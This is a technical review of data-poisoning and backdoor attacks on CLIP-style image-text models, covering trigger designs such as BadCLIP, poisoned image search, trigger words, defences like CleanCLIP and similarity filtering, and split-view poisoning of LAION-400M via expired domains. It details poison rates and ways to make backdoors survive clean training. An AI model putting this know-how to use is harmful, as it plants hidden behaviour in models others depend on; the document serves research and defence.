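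This does not settle what happened in the original models. Xiang and colleagues started from OpenAI's finished weights instead of training from scratch, and their backdoor worked almost every time. When almost every patched image falls well inside the target class, two classifiers are likely to give it the same label. At a success rate of about 50%, many patched images may lie near the boundary between classes, where a small difference between classifiers can change the label. Until someone repeats the comparison on models trained from scratch with a weak backdoor, a linear probe that shows no backdoor is not good evidence that a model is safe for zero-shot use.

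## Triggers beyond the plain patch: BadCLIP and its successors

A checkerboard patch is easy for a model to learn but also easy for a person to see. Researchers have therefore tried triggers that spread faintly over the whole image, distort it slightly, or occur in ordinary pictures and sentences. These triggers differ in what the model has to learn and in what someone checking the data could notice.

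### What the model must learn

A blended trigger mixes a faint second picture into the photograph. *CleanCLIP* used random noise at 20% strength, and Huang and colleagues used a nearly transparent picture of Hello Kitty. Like a patch, the pattern is the same in every poisoned image, but no single region stands out. Huang and colleagues also tested regular stripes and a colour filter called Nashville. A viewer would probably take a filtered picture for an ordinary edited photograph.

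WaNet, an image-warping trigger, bends the photograph slightly instead of adding a pattern, and few people would notice the change without the original beside it. Warping should also be harder to learn than a patch, because its effect on the pixels depends on the photograph. In the linear encoder from the previous section, a patch adds the same features $p$ to every image, so one poisoned pair pushes a new triggered image with strength $|p|^2$. If warping adds features $p_k$ to the poisoned image and $p$ to the new one, the strength is $p_k \cdot p$. For changes of equal size, this is smaller than $|p|^2$ unless the two changes are identical.

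When the captions match the images, the model has less reason to learn the patch. Each image contributes $-\log q$ to the contrastive loss, where $q$ is the probability the model gives to the right caption. The gradient with respect to the pair's similarity $s$ is

$$
\frac{\partial(-\log q)}{\partial s} = -\frac{1-q}{\tau}.
$$

Once the model recognises bananas, $q$ is close to 1 for a banana photograph with a true caption, so little push remains. For a dog photograph with a banana caption, $q$ starts near 0, and the push stays strong until the model learns to use a feature of the image that predicts the caption. Only the patch does so consistently.

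### Success rates by trigger

*CleanCLIP* and Huang and colleagues both trained models from scratch on CC3M and assumed that attackers control only the data. *CleanCLIP* poisoned 1,500 of the three million pairs, or 0.05%, for every trigger. Huang and colleagues varied the poison rate, which is shown in brackets.

| Trigger | *CleanCLIP*, ResNet-50 | Huang and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Huang and colleagues, vision transformer |
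|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.9% | 100% (0.01%) | 99.8% (0.1%) |
| Blended picture | 99.5% | 75.9% (0.1%) | 95.8% (0.1%) |
| Warping | 99.2% | 83.8% (0.1%) | 12.2% (0.1%) |
| Patch with matched captions | 83.6% | 95.0% (0.07%) | 19.0% (0.07%) |
| Stripes | not tested | 67.3% (0.1%) | 82.9% (0.1%) |
| Colour filter | not tested | 78.7% (0.1%) | 41.4% (0.1%) |
| Pattern from an image generator | not tested | 98.3% (0.1%) | 13.2% (0.1%) |

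Huang and colleagues report in their abstract an almost perfect success rate with only 0.01% of the data poisoned. Their results support this for the patch on a ResNet-50 and for the targeted attack on a single image. They used seven to ten times as much poison for the other triggers, which mostly did worse. They chose these rates by a coarse search for the smallest amount that worked well, so the invisible triggers probably need more poison than the patch.

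Any finer ranking is unreliable. The computing time Huang and colleagues report implies that they trained one model per result, whereas Carlini and Terzis found wide margins of error even in averages over 32 models. The order also changes with the dataset. At the same poison rate and with the same type of encoder, warping succeeded 92.3% of the time on CC12M, a larger relative of CC3M, but only 35.8% on RedCaps, a collection of captioned pictures from Reddit. Stripes rose from 61.7% on CC12M to 97.9% on RedCaps. Only the patch stayed near the top throughout, succeeding at least 96.9% of the time at a poison rate of 0.01%.

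The patch results are also much stronger than those of Carlini and Terzis, whose backdoor worked about half the time with 300 poisoned images. In *CleanCLIP*, the success rate was 98.1% with 300 poisoned images and 95.3% with 75. Longer training could explain some of the difference, since *CleanCLIP* made 64 passes through the data instead of 30. But Huang and colleagues made 30 passes with the same batch size as Carlini and Terzis, used a similar black-and-white patch, and reached 100% with about 230 poisoned pairs.

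The captions are a more likely cause. Both later papers used captions with the same stock phrasings as the zero-shot test, whereas Carlini and Terzis took theirs from the training dataset. Both later papers also used "banana" as the target, and some classes may be easier targets than others. Neither paper tested these explanations.

### Hard to see and easy to forget

Matched captions make poisoned pairs harder to find. *CleanCLIP* used OpenAI's CLIP to score how well each image fitted its caption, and flagged the worst fits. This caught 65% of the 1,500 pairs with a patch and 54% of those with a blended trigger, but only three of the 1,500 matched-caption pairs. LAION's similarity filter relies on the same signal.

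Invisible triggers were also easier to remove from these models than visible patches. *CleanCLIP* introduces a defence that continues training on clean pairs and adds a loss comparing images with images and captions with captions. With only 10,000 clean pairs, this defence reduced the success rate of warping to 0.2% and of the blended trigger to 5.9%, but the patch still worked 53% of the time and the matched-caption patch 27.5%.

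### BadCLIP: fitting the trigger to the model

Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *BadCLIP*, designed a visible patch to better survive this kind of clean training. An arbitrary patch has nothing to do with bananas, so poisoning has to create the whole association by changing the encoders, and clean training can undo those changes. Liang and colleagues instead fitted the patch to an existing model before poisoning, so that adding it to a photograph already moved the photograph's embedding towards those of banana captions and real banana photographs.

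In an invented example, a dog photograph with a checkerboard patch has a similarity of 0.27 to "a photo of a dog" and 0.15 to "a photo of a banana" before poisoning, so poisoning must close a gap of 0.12. If a fitted patch changes the starting similarities to 0.23 and 0.21, the gap is only 0.02, and the poisoned model can stay closer to the original.

Fitting the patch to real banana photographs is also meant to help the backdoor persist through training on clean data. Such data contains banana photographs with true captions, and training on them keeps their embeddings close to that of the word "banana". If the encoder represents patched images in much the same way, this training should do little to separate them from the word.

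In the main experiments, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's released CLIP on 500,000 pairs from CC3M, of which 1,500 (0.3%) were poisoned. This poison rate was six times the rate in *CleanCLIP*'s training from scratch. The patch covered 0.5% of the image, the same share as in the original experiment by Carlini and Terzis. The table gives success rates on ImageNet for BadCLIP and for earlier triggers in the same set-up.

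| Trigger | No defence | After ordinary training on clean pairs | After CleanCLIP's defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | 96.3% | 64.5% | 17.1% |
| Blended picture | 97.7% | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Stripes | 80.4% | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Hidden pattern that differs for each image | 50.3% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| TrojanVQA | 98.2% | 84.5% | 44.3% |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 92.5% | 89.6% |

After the defence, BadCLIP reached 89.6% and TrojanVQA, an earlier attack on models that answer questions about images, reached 44.3%, a gap of 45.3 percentage points. Without a defence, the gap was only 0.6 points, so fitting the trigger mainly helped the backdoor survive the defence. The hidden pattern that varies from image to image did worst even without a defence, as one would expect if poisoned pairs reinforce each other through what they share.

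After the defence, a patch fitted only to captions succeeded 74.5% of the time, and one fitted only to images succeeded 65.2% of the time. Fitting the patch to both raised the success rate to 87.6%, and choosing the images to poison more carefully added another two points.

A patch that already pushes an unmodified model towards "banana" might fool that model without any poisoning. Liang and colleagues describe this as the ideal case, but in their main results they don't report the fitted patch's success rate on the clean model. That figure would show how much of the 98.8% comes from the patch alone. Poisoning clearly contributed, because success rose with the number of poisoned pairs up to 1,500.

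The result also assumes an attacker who has the model's weights and controls its training. Liang and colleagues argue that the same pairs could work for an attacker who controls only the data, since the poisoned model trains with the standard loss. But in their experiments, they fitted the patch to the same model they then poisoned. A web crawl might be used to train a future model with a different encoder, and a patch fitted to today's CLIP might not work on it.

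Huang and colleagues provide a little evidence on this point. The image-generator trigger in their table comes from an attack that also optimises its trigger in advance, for contrastive learning in general. The attack succeeded 98.3% of the time in a ResNet-50 trained from scratch and 13.2% in a vision transformer. That could mean such triggers transfer poorly between encoders, but the transformer's clean accuracy was only 6.4%, less than half that of the others, so the training run may have gone wrong.

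### Fitted triggers and linear probes

Unlike the earlier attacks, BadCLIP also remained effective under a linear probe. The plain patch's success rate fell from 96.3% in zero-shot classification to 0.18% under the probe, close to chance for 1,000 classes, and the other earlier triggers did no better. BadCLIP had a success rate of 99.1% under the probe, and 66.4% after CleanCLIP's defence.

Carlini and Terzis reported the same kind of gap between zero-shot classification and probes, but a much smaller one. BadCLIP's patch was fitted to both captions and real photographs of the target, so the result fits the idea that ordinary poisoning pulls patched images towards the captions but not towards the photographs.

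Other experiments do not show such a large gap. In *CleanCLIP*, a plain patch succeeded 89.8% of the time under a probe in a model trained from scratch, and Xiang and colleagues found almost no gap in a model they had fine-tuned. The strength of the training may matter. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned at a learning rate 500 times lower than the initial rate *CleanCLIP* used to train from scratch, which may have left the image embeddings of patched pictures mostly unchanged.

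### A later comparison, and another attack called BadCLIP

*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) compared several triggers in a fine-tuned vision transformer. On STL-10, a ten-class image dataset, BadCLIP succeeded 98.2% of the time without a defence and 53.4% after CleanCLIP. The plain patch succeeded only 16.9% of the time after CleanCLIP, which agrees with the original finding that BadCLIP is harder to remove. But three other attacks withstood CleanCLIP better than BadCLIP did, with success rates of 90.9% for TrojanVQA, 79.0% for matched-caption triggers and 72.8% for printed objects.

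These models had 10% of their training images poisoned, more than 30 times BadCLIP's original rate, and every trigger worked almost perfectly before the defence. The experiment therefore shows little about how the triggers compare at low poisoning rates. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also report results for ten ImageNet classes. However, their figures for BadCLIP without a defence, 58.6% clean accuracy and 98.8% attack success, match those that Liang and colleagues obtained on all 1,000 classes, so the two sets of figures are probably not independent measurements.

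Bai and colleagues published a different attack, also called BadCLIP, in the same year. It targets prompt learning, in which a user adapts CLIP to a task by training a small set of input vectors to replace hand-written phrases such as "a photo of a". According to Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models*, the attack learns both image and text triggers during this step. The attacker therefore needs control of the adaptation, and the results have little bearing on poisoned web data. In this report, "BadCLIP" means the attack by Liang and colleagues.

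### BadCLIP++

Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *BadCLIP++*, extended BadCLIP with a less conspicuous trigger, a patch that resembles the QR codes people are used to seeing on posters and packaging. The attacker also makes the captions less conspicuous by inserting a phrase about the target into the original caption instead of replacing it, so the text still partly describes the image. Keeping the original text weakens the caption's link to the target, so the attacker chooses pairs whose altered captions remain close to the target.

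*BadCLIP++* again fits the patch to an existing model, this time so that patched images cluster tightly near the average embedding of real images of the target. It considers both an attacker who can only poison the data and one who controls training. The first still needs a pretrained reference model to fit the patch. The second can also add loss terms that strengthen the backdoor and keep the model close to its original weights.

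A mathematical argument explains why such a backdoor might survive further training. One small step of size $\eta$ on clean data changes the backdoor's loss by approximately

$$
\Delta L_{\text{backdoor}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{clean}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{backdoor}} .
$$

If the dot product of the two gradients is positive or zero, then to a first approximation the step does not raise the backdoor's loss, and so does not weaken the backdoor. *BadCLIP++* proves that this condition holds when patched images lie close enough to real images of the target, relative to the distance between the target and other classes. The proof covers only small updates with the ordinary contrastive loss, so it does not guarantee that the backdoor will survive large updates or a defence that uses a different loss.

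The reported success rate is 99.99% at a poison rate of 0.3%, and above 99.9% under 19 defences. These figures don't show how much the success depends on control of training. In physical tests the rate fell to 65.03%, which is probably a better guide to how well the trigger would work in front of a camera.

### Ordinary objects and words

Everyday objects can also be triggers. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found that printed objects succeeded 99.5% of the time on STL-10, again with 10% of the images poisoned. They also tested text placed in the image, which can mislead CLIP without any poisoning because the model responds partly to the words in a picture. Like BadCLIP's fitted patch, the written word "banana" is already related to the target before the attacker changes the model.

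Zhang, Yu and colleagues used common words as triggers. They fine-tuned CLIP for image search in which the user supplies a picture and a sentence describing how the result should differ from it. On CIRR, a dataset of everyday photographs, the trigger was "flower" and the target was a picture of Hello Kitty. The attacker doesn't have to tamper with the query, because users will type the word themselves. The query looks normal, but users would notice if they kept getting the same unrelated picture.

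A common word has a disadvantage that a checkerboard lacks. The checkerboard appears only in poisoned pairs, but "flower" also appears in clean examples that lead to the right pictures. If $M_w$ poisoned and $N_w$ clean examples contain the word, the share that points to the attacker's target is

$$
r = \frac{M_w}{M_w+N_w}.
$$

$r$ is 1 for an artificial patch no matter how few poisoned pairs there are, but it can be very small for a common word even if the attacker adds many poisoned pairs.

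The results follow this pattern. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues changed the target of every training example that contained "flower", making $r$ equal to 1, the Hello Kitty picture appeared in the top five for 99.5% of queries with the word (Hit@5). This rate fell to 73.5% when they changed only some of those examples, and to 56.6% when they left all the original examples alone and added altered copies of other examples. An unpoisoned model never returned the picture in the top five.

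Adding ChatGPT-written sentences containing the word "flower" gave only 2.3% and lowered the model's ordinary top-five accuracy from 70.5% to 61.7%. Zhang, Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to the quality of the poisoned examples. The model may have learned to recognise the generated sentences, which had not been matched to the pictures, instead of the word itself.

They also compared the word with a plain patch and a blended trigger, using the same number of poisoned examples, and reported 99.5% for the word, 73.0% for the patch and 58.9% for the blended trigger. But the figure for the word comes from the setting in which no clean example contains that word. An outsider who can only add pages to the web could not arrange that for a common word.

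The attacker in this study controls both the data and the fine-tuning, and can adjust how often the backdoor works by altering the poisoned images during training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues give the example of a merchant who trains a product search model to promote certain items. A merchant with that much control could put the items at the top of the results directly, so the attack makes more sense for someone who supplies a model that others will run.

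## Poisoned image search: wrong results for a class of queries or a trigger phrase

Most of the attacks described so far cause a wrong label. An image search engine returns a ranked list of pictures instead, so an attacker has to move an unwanted picture up the list. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang and colleagues give the example of a user who makes an ordinary search for a child playing with a dog and gets hateful images.

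### Wrong pictures for a whole class of queries

Yang and colleagues tested three attacks. All of them use ordinary captions and ordinary pictures in false pairs, with no trigger.

The single-image attack pairs many captions about sheep with one photograph of an aeroplane. It succeeds if a search for sheep returns that photograph. The poisoned pairs have the same form as those in Carlini and Terzis's targeted attack, which also pairs one image with many captions.

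The class attack pairs captions about sheep with various aeroplane photographs. The test uses new sheep captions and new aeroplane photographs, so the attack succeeds only if the model has learned a general link between sheep in text and aeroplanes in pictures. The multi-class attack plants two such links at once, for example from sheep to aeroplanes and from sofas to birds.

The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on two datasets, Flickr-PASCAL and COCO. Flickr-PASCAL combines about 159,000 captioned pairs from Flickr30k with half of PASCAL, a set of 1,000 pictures in 20 classes with five captions per picture. The Flickr-PASCAL searches covered the other half of PASCAL, which has 500 pictures, 25 of them aeroplanes. The COCO searches covered 3,900 pictures, 50 per class. The single-image and class attacks used 125 poisoned pairs (0.08%) on Flickr-PASCAL and 1,420 (0.24%) on COCO. The multi-class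 attack used about twice as many.

The table gives results for the poisoned model, with the baseline in brackets.

| Attack | Dataset | Query and unwanted result | Hit@10 | Average MinRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | Flickr-PASCAL | Sheep, one aeroplane picture | 0.968 (0.032) | 2.2 (79) |
| Single image | COCO | Boat, one dog picture | 0.784 (0.036) | 12.7 (154) |
| Class | Flickr-PASCAL | Sheep, aeroplanes | 0.936 (0.200) | 2.2 (51) |
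| Class | COCO | Boat, dogs | 0.516 (0.116) | 15.3 (123) |
| Multi-class | Flickr-PASCAL | Sheep, aeroplanes | 0.976 (0.216) | 2.2 (47) |
| Multi-class | Flickr-PASCAL | Sofa, birds | 0.552 (0.208) | 12.8 (34) |
| Multi-class | COCO | Boat, dogs | 0.604 (0.120) | 13.9 (125) |
| Multi-class | COCO | Zebra, trains | 0.516 (0.032) | 12.8 (288) |

For the class attack on Flickr-PASCAL, Hit@5 was 0.864, against a baseline of 0.088. A query counts as a hit if at least one of the 25 aeroplane pictures appears in the top five, so this doesn't mean that most of the results were wrong. An aeroplane came first for 28% of the queries, so someone searching for sheep would usually see something else at the top and an aeroplane a little further down. Yang and colleagues seem to count positions from 0, because their MinRank averages would otherwise be too low to fit their Hit@k figures, so a MinRank of 2.2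 is roughly third place.

The baseline makes the attack look slightly weaker than it was because it uses captions chosen at random from all classes. About one in 20 of those would be about aeroplanes, so an aeroplane would be a correct result. For sheep captions, the original CLIP returned an aeroplane in the top five only 0.8% of the time.

On COCO, a user searching for boats would find a dog among the first ten results about half the time, but in first place for only about 1% of queries. Much of the difference from Flickr-PASCAL may come from collection size, since position 15 among 3,900 pictures is proportionally about as close to the top as position 2 among 500. Real search engines hold far more pictures than either collection. Adding pictures can only push a single target image down, whereas for the class attack it can also add aeroplanes that might rank highly.

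### How much of the sheep data was poisoned

The 0.08% poison rate understates the influence of the false pairs, because they competed mainly with other captions about sheep. PASCAL's training half has 25 sheep pictures with five captions each, which gives 125 captions, the same as the number of poisoned pairs. There were therefore as many false pairs as labelled true ones, even if every caption also stayed in the data with its true picture, as the formal description of the attack implies. Flickr30k probably adds some unlabelled pictures of sheep.

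The trigger word "flower" had the same problem. A dataset the size of LAION-400M would contain far more than 125 genuine captions about sheep, so the class attack would probably need many more poisoned pairs. However, Yang and colleagues found that poisoning 0.03% of Flickr-PASCAL, about 50 pairs, was enough to lower MinRank to 6.

Yang and colleagues also tried every combination of the 20 PASCAL classes. The average MinRank was around 10 in most cases, so sheep and aeroplanes were an easier pair than usual. Attacks that aimed to return pictures of people did worst. Many pictures in other classes, such as chairs and television screens, also contain people, and the researchers think these pictures diluted the poison.

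The attack also worked on pictures from a different source. The researchers poisoned a model with Visual Genome captions and pictures, using keywords such as "lamb" and "jet" to find the two classes, and then searched the PASCAL collection. Hit@5 was 0.880, against 0.176 for the baseline, and MinRank fell from 35 to 2. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which pictures a search engine will hold. But both datasets consist of everyday photographs with plain descriptions, so the result is weak evidence of how the attack would work on, for example, medical scans.

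### Which encoder carries the effect

Training on a false pair can bring the encodings of a sheep caption and an aeroplane picture closer together by changing either one. To find out which encoder mattered more, Yang and colleagues repeated the class attack with one or both encoders frozen, so training could not change them. The table shows averages over five runs on Flickr-PASCAL.

| Encoders that training could change | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | Average MinRank |
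|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.208 | 0.861 | 2.4 |
| Image encoder only | 0.130 | 0.834 | 2.8 |
| Text encoder only | 0.251 | 0.754 | 3.8 |
| Neither | 0.000 | 0.003 | 83.6 |

Changing either encoder alone could produce most of the attack's effect. Changing only the text encoder put an aeroplane first more often than changing only the image encoder, but gave a worse average position. A single run on COCO showed the same pattern.

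One possible reason for the difference in first places is that moving the query affects two similarities at once. Let $t$ be the embedding of a sheep caption, $a$ that of a sheep picture and $b$ that of an aeroplane picture. The aeroplane ranks above the sheep when

$$
t\cdot b - t\cdot a > 0 .
$$

If only $t$ can move, moving it towards aeroplane pictures can raise the first term and lower the second. If only the pictures can move, poisoning raises the first term, but the true pairs keep sheep pictures close to sheep captions, which keeps the second term high. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

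They also measured how far the embeddings in poisoned models had moved from those in clean ones, but the results conflict. In the main experiment, the image embeddings moved more. When they repeated it five times on Flickr-PASCAL, the text embeddings moved more, with an average cosine distance of 0.103 against 0.094 for the image embeddings. When the data had only one caption per image, the image embeddings again moved slightly more. The freezing test is better evidence because it measures the search results directly rather than total movement, most of which may be unrelated to sheep.

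This result differs from the targeted attack of Carlini and Terzis, in which poisoning appeared to shift the image embedding. The class attack involves many captions and many images, so it isn't obvious whether the text or image embeddings would shift. A model's owner therefore couldn't rely on a linear probe to find the fault.

### A similarity filter and a little clean training

Yang and colleagues found that filtering the training data prevented the class attack. They used a different CLIP model to compare each image with its caption and discarded pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.20. Clean pairs in Flickr-PASCAL clustered around 0.25 and poisoned ones around 0.15. After training on the filtered data, the model put an aeroplane in the top five for 0.8% of sheep queries, the same rate as the original CLIP. Its results for other queries were as good as before.

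This experiment favoured the filter because a picture of an aeroplane with a caption about sheep is a blatant mismatch, and people had written the clean captions specifically to describe the pictures. Alt-text from the web often fits its picture loosely, so the similarity scores of clean and poisoned pairs would overlap more. Still, LAION-400M's cut-off of 0.3 was stricter than the one used here and would probably have removed most pairs of this kind.

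Further training on clean data also removed the attack. Fifty steps on Visual Genome (6,400 pairs) reduced Hit@10 from 0.936 to 0.032. The poisoned models had started from a pretrained CLIP, and ten passes over poisoned data had apparently changed it only superficially. The experiment doesn't show how quickly clean data would undo poison that was present during pretraining.

Someone who can add pictures to the searched collection may not need to poison the training data. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) describes an image altered to lie close to many queries. One such image, prepared with 100 random queries, came first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries, while no unaltered picture came first for more than 102. Users would soon notice a picture that appeared in every search, but the same method can also target queries about a chosen subject. The class attack has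 the advantage of affecting ordinary aeroplane pictures, including ones the attacker never touched.

### Captions whose background also fits

In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao and colleagues trained each model from scratch with ten passes over one million pairs from either CC3M or the YFCC subset. Their method chooses captions based on the background they describe as well as the class they name.

Suppose an attacker wants the model to mistake a picture of something else for a refrigerator. A caption about a girl leaning on an open refrigerator names the right class but also describes the girl. A caption about a refrigerator between dish cupboards in a kitchen fits the class throughout. The first caption scored 75.3 on the researchers' measure of similarity to "refrigerator", and the second scored 87.7.

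The calculation from the targeted attack shows why this should help. Write the embedding of each poisoned caption as $v_k = c + r_k$, where $c$ is the part that all captions about refrigerators share and $r_k$ comes from the rest of the caption. The total push on the image is

$$
\sum_{k=1}^{M} v_k = M c + \sum_{k=1}^{M} r_k .
$$

Unrelated backgrounds point in different directions and partly cancel, which is why ordinary captions still work. A kitchen background points in roughly the same direction as $c$, so it adds to the push in that direction. Real text encoders do not represent a sentence as an exact sum of its parts, but Yao and colleagues found that their captions lay closer to the centre of the target class than the originals did.

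The method first ranks existing captions by how well the background suits the class. It then uses a text generator, guided by the matching pictures, to write more captions, and discards new ones that are too similar to each other. The single-image attack used 35 poisoned captions for each of 24 images, or 840 poisoned pairs in a million. Selected captions raised the number of successful classification attacks from 15 to 23 on CC3M and from 16 to 22 (66.67% to 91.67%) on YFCC.

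With selecting or rewriting alone, the attack succeeded on 20 or 21 images on CC3M; the text and the table differ on which did better. Caption variety mattered at least as much, which is consistent with the earlier argument for it. The attack succeeded on only 18 images when nothing was done to keep the generated captions different.

Yao and colleagues describe a search version of the single-image attack, in which a query about refrigerators would return the target picture. However, they report only classification results for the attack. The fine-tuning experiment with the aeroplane photograph is still the best evidence of what a searcher would see in this case.

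### A word or sentence as the trigger

In the same study, the researchers also planted text triggers. They paired pictures of boats with unrelated captions and added a trigger to each caption. One trigger was the meaningless word "zx", used with 20 pictures that had five captions each, which made 100 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data. The other was the sentence "Please return high-quality results", used with 50 pictures. They do not state how many captions each of these pictures had, but five each would make 250 pairs.

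To test the models, they added the trigger to COCO captions and used those captions to search a collection of COCO pictures. An unpoisoned model ranked a picture of a boat first for 0.4% of these queries.

| Training data | Trigger | Hit@1, ordinary captions | Hit@1, selected captions | Hit@5, selected captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Word | 72.13% | 92.66% | 98.87% |
| CC3M | Sentence | 64.41% | 98.68% | 99.81% |
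| YFCC | Word | 50.47% | 70.62% | 91.71% |
| YFCC | Sentence | 67.04% | 79.10% | 94.92% |

A search for a cat would usually return a boat first if the query contained the trigger, and should work normally otherwise. On CC3M, 50 to 75 poisoned pairs were enough to raise Hit@5 above 80% with either trigger. On YFCC, this took about 75 pairs for the word trigger and 250 for the sentence trigger. Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to YFCC's noisier captions, which make any association, including a false one, harder to learn.

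These attacks, which used a larger dataset and training from scratch, needed less poison than the class attack on sheep. This is likely because clean captions almost never contain "zx" or a polite request for good results, so few clean examples linked the triggers to other images.

The advantage of selected captions is less certain than it looks in the table, because each figure seems to come from a single trained model. With the word trigger on CC3M, rewriting captions without selecting them first gave a Hit@1 of 65.26%, lower than with ordinary captions. Either rewriting alone weakens this attack, or differences of several points can arise by chance.

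Defences made the attacks less successful but did not stop them. On CC3M, SafeCLIP lowered Hit@1 to 29.72% for the trigger word and 60.96% for the trigger sentence. CleanCLIP, which adds training on clean pairs, left Hit@1 at 90.66% and 86.63%. RoCLIP reduced the word's Hit@1 to 48.21%, but a boat still appeared in the top five for 90.40% of queries. ONION, a filter that looks for words that don't belong in a sentence, found only about 3.2% of the captions containing the trigger sentence. The paper reports no figure for "zx", which is the kind of word such a filter should catch.

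They also did not test the simple filter that undid the attack on sheep queries. The new captions are more fluent than the originals by a standard measure, but they still misdescribe their images. SafeCLIP, which holds back pairs whose image and caption don't seem to match, was the most effective of the three training defences. That suggests a similarity filter would remove at least some of the poisoned pairs.

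The attacker's harder problem is getting the trigger into other people's queries. Few people would type "zx" by accident, and an attacker who types it changes only their own results. The sentence is a more plausible trigger, because an application might add a stock phrase like it to every query before passing the query to the model. But all of the application's users would then get boats, and somebody would quickly notice. The attack could do more damage if only certain users or applications added the phrase.

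The high success rates also lack independent confirmation. When Xiang and colleagues reproduced the attack in a pretrained CLIP, it reached a Hit@5 of only 7.5%, and 21.5% at best. Unlike BadTextTower, a backdoor they built by altering the text encoder directly, the attack transferred poorly to other uses.

### From image to text

Search can also take a picture as the query and return captions. The same false pair should affect both directions. If training has raised the similarity between a dog picture and a caption about boats, each will rank higher when the other is the query. The two effects can differ in size because the caption competes with other captions and the picture with other pictures. Yang and colleagues used image-to-text search only to check that their models still worked normally.

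In *Semantic Shield*, Ishmam and Thomas (2024) measured the attack in this direction, using 100 images to search for captions. They paired dog pictures with boat captions and trained on COCO or Flickr30k. Their formal description instead gives the goal as making a boat caption return dog pictures. Without a defence, a boat caption ranked first for 18% of the dog pictures on COCO and in the top ten for 82%. On Flickr30k, the figures were 29% and about 82%.

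With two false links at once, the dog pictures on COCO returned a boat caption first 77% of the time. It is odd that adding a second goal would make the first so much easier, even with twice as much poison in total. Several results are also identical to two decimal places on both datasets, and many are not whole percentages, although a single test with 100 queries could only give whole percentages. The figures are good evidence that image queries are vulnerable, but they are not a reliable measure of exactly how vulnerable they are.

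Ishmam and Thomas also tested image triggers, with 0.01% of the data poisoned. When the query image carried a patch, the top-ranked caption was about the attacker's class for 90.66% of queries on COCO and 91.97% on Flickr30k. The warping trigger WaNet and another faint trigger reached 100%. If the 0.01% refers to image-caption pairs, this took roughly 60 poisoned pairs on COCO and 16 on Flickr30k. These counts are surprisingly low for the faint triggers, which Huang and colleagues found harder to plant than a patch, and the experiment needs repeating.

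*Semantic Shield* uses a language model to identify the visual features a caption implies, such as paws for a dog, and trains the image encoder to rely on regions that show them. This defence reduced the 82% figure for dog pictures on COCO to 2.5%.

Of these studies, only *BadCM* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) measured triggers in both image and text queries under the same conditions. It attacked older search models that learn from class labels, rather than CLIP-style models, and poisoned 5% of the training data. Its score is high when results from the attacker's class rank above the others. On COCO, a visible patch in image queries scored 70.0 and a rare word in text queries scored 77.5. Triggers designed to be hard to notice scored 71.6 for images and 65.0 for text, so neither direction was clearly safer. The paper gives no score for an unpoisoned model, so it is hard to tell how much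 of each figure is due to the attack.

Further clean training may weaken image triggers in search, as it weakened the class attack on sheep. For *BadCLIP++*, Liang and colleagues applied CleanCLIP's defence to backdoored CLIP models on COCO, then searched with triggered queries. With a plain patch as the trigger, the attacker's class ranked first for 0.4% of queries and in the top ten for 1.6%. It ranked first for 58.9% with the original BadCLIP attack and 96.6% with BadCLIP++. Before the defence, the plain patch had worked 97% of the time in ordinary classification, but the researchers report no search results from that stage. Its low search figures could mean that the defence removed the backdoor or that the patch never worked well in search.

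## Poisoning LAION-400M through expired web domains

In the experiments described so far, the researchers added the poisoned pairs to the training data themselves, but an outside attacker has to get them into a dataset that other people compiled. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could do this cheaply to LAION-400M through split-view poisoning, because some of the web domains on the dataset's list had expired and anyone could buy them.

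### What happens when a domain lapses

In *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, Schuhmann (2021) recommends downloading the images with img2dataset, a program that can fetch 100 million of them in about 20 hours on one machine. The original list gave each image's address, caption and a few details such as its size, but nothing that would let a user check whether the address still returned the same image.

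A domain's owner pays a recurring fee to keep it. If the payments stop, someone else can register the domain and decide what its addresses return. Suppose a fruit grower's website had 400 pictures of apples on the list when it closed. A new owner could register the domain and serve one photograph of a dog at all 400 addresses. Anyone who then downloaded LAION-400M would get 400 copies of the dog photograph, each with an old caption about apples. These pairs have the same form as those in Carlini and Terzis's targeted attack.

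The new owner doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, but cannot affect copies that people already have. Without a new owner, the 400 images would be missing from a fresh download, so the poison doesn't replace any working images.

Because the list fixes the captions, an attacker can choose among them only by choosing which domains to buy.

Criminals already buy expired domains to carry out attacks. Carlini and colleagues cite cases in which attackers took over the domains of defunct banks, or domains from which other websites still loaded code, and used them to spread malware.

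### How much of the dataset was for sale

Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets, once in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if none of the four lookups found a record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They left out names held by squatters, who buy domains to resell them. The table shows some of their results, with minimum values in the last two columns.

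| Dataset | Released | Entries | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

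LAION-2B-en is the English part of LAION-5B, COYO-700M is another large web collection, and the last two are collections of celebrity faces.

About 2.9 million images, or 0.71% of LAION-400M, were on domains that were for sale. An attacker with $1,000 could have controlled about 204,000 of them. At July 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of the dataset, or about 41,000 images, would have cost less than $60 a year. That is about 0.15 cents per image, compared with half a cent for the $1,000 purchase. The price per image is lowest for domains that host many images. The researchers checked prices for only 10,000 domains per dataset, so more images may have been for sale.

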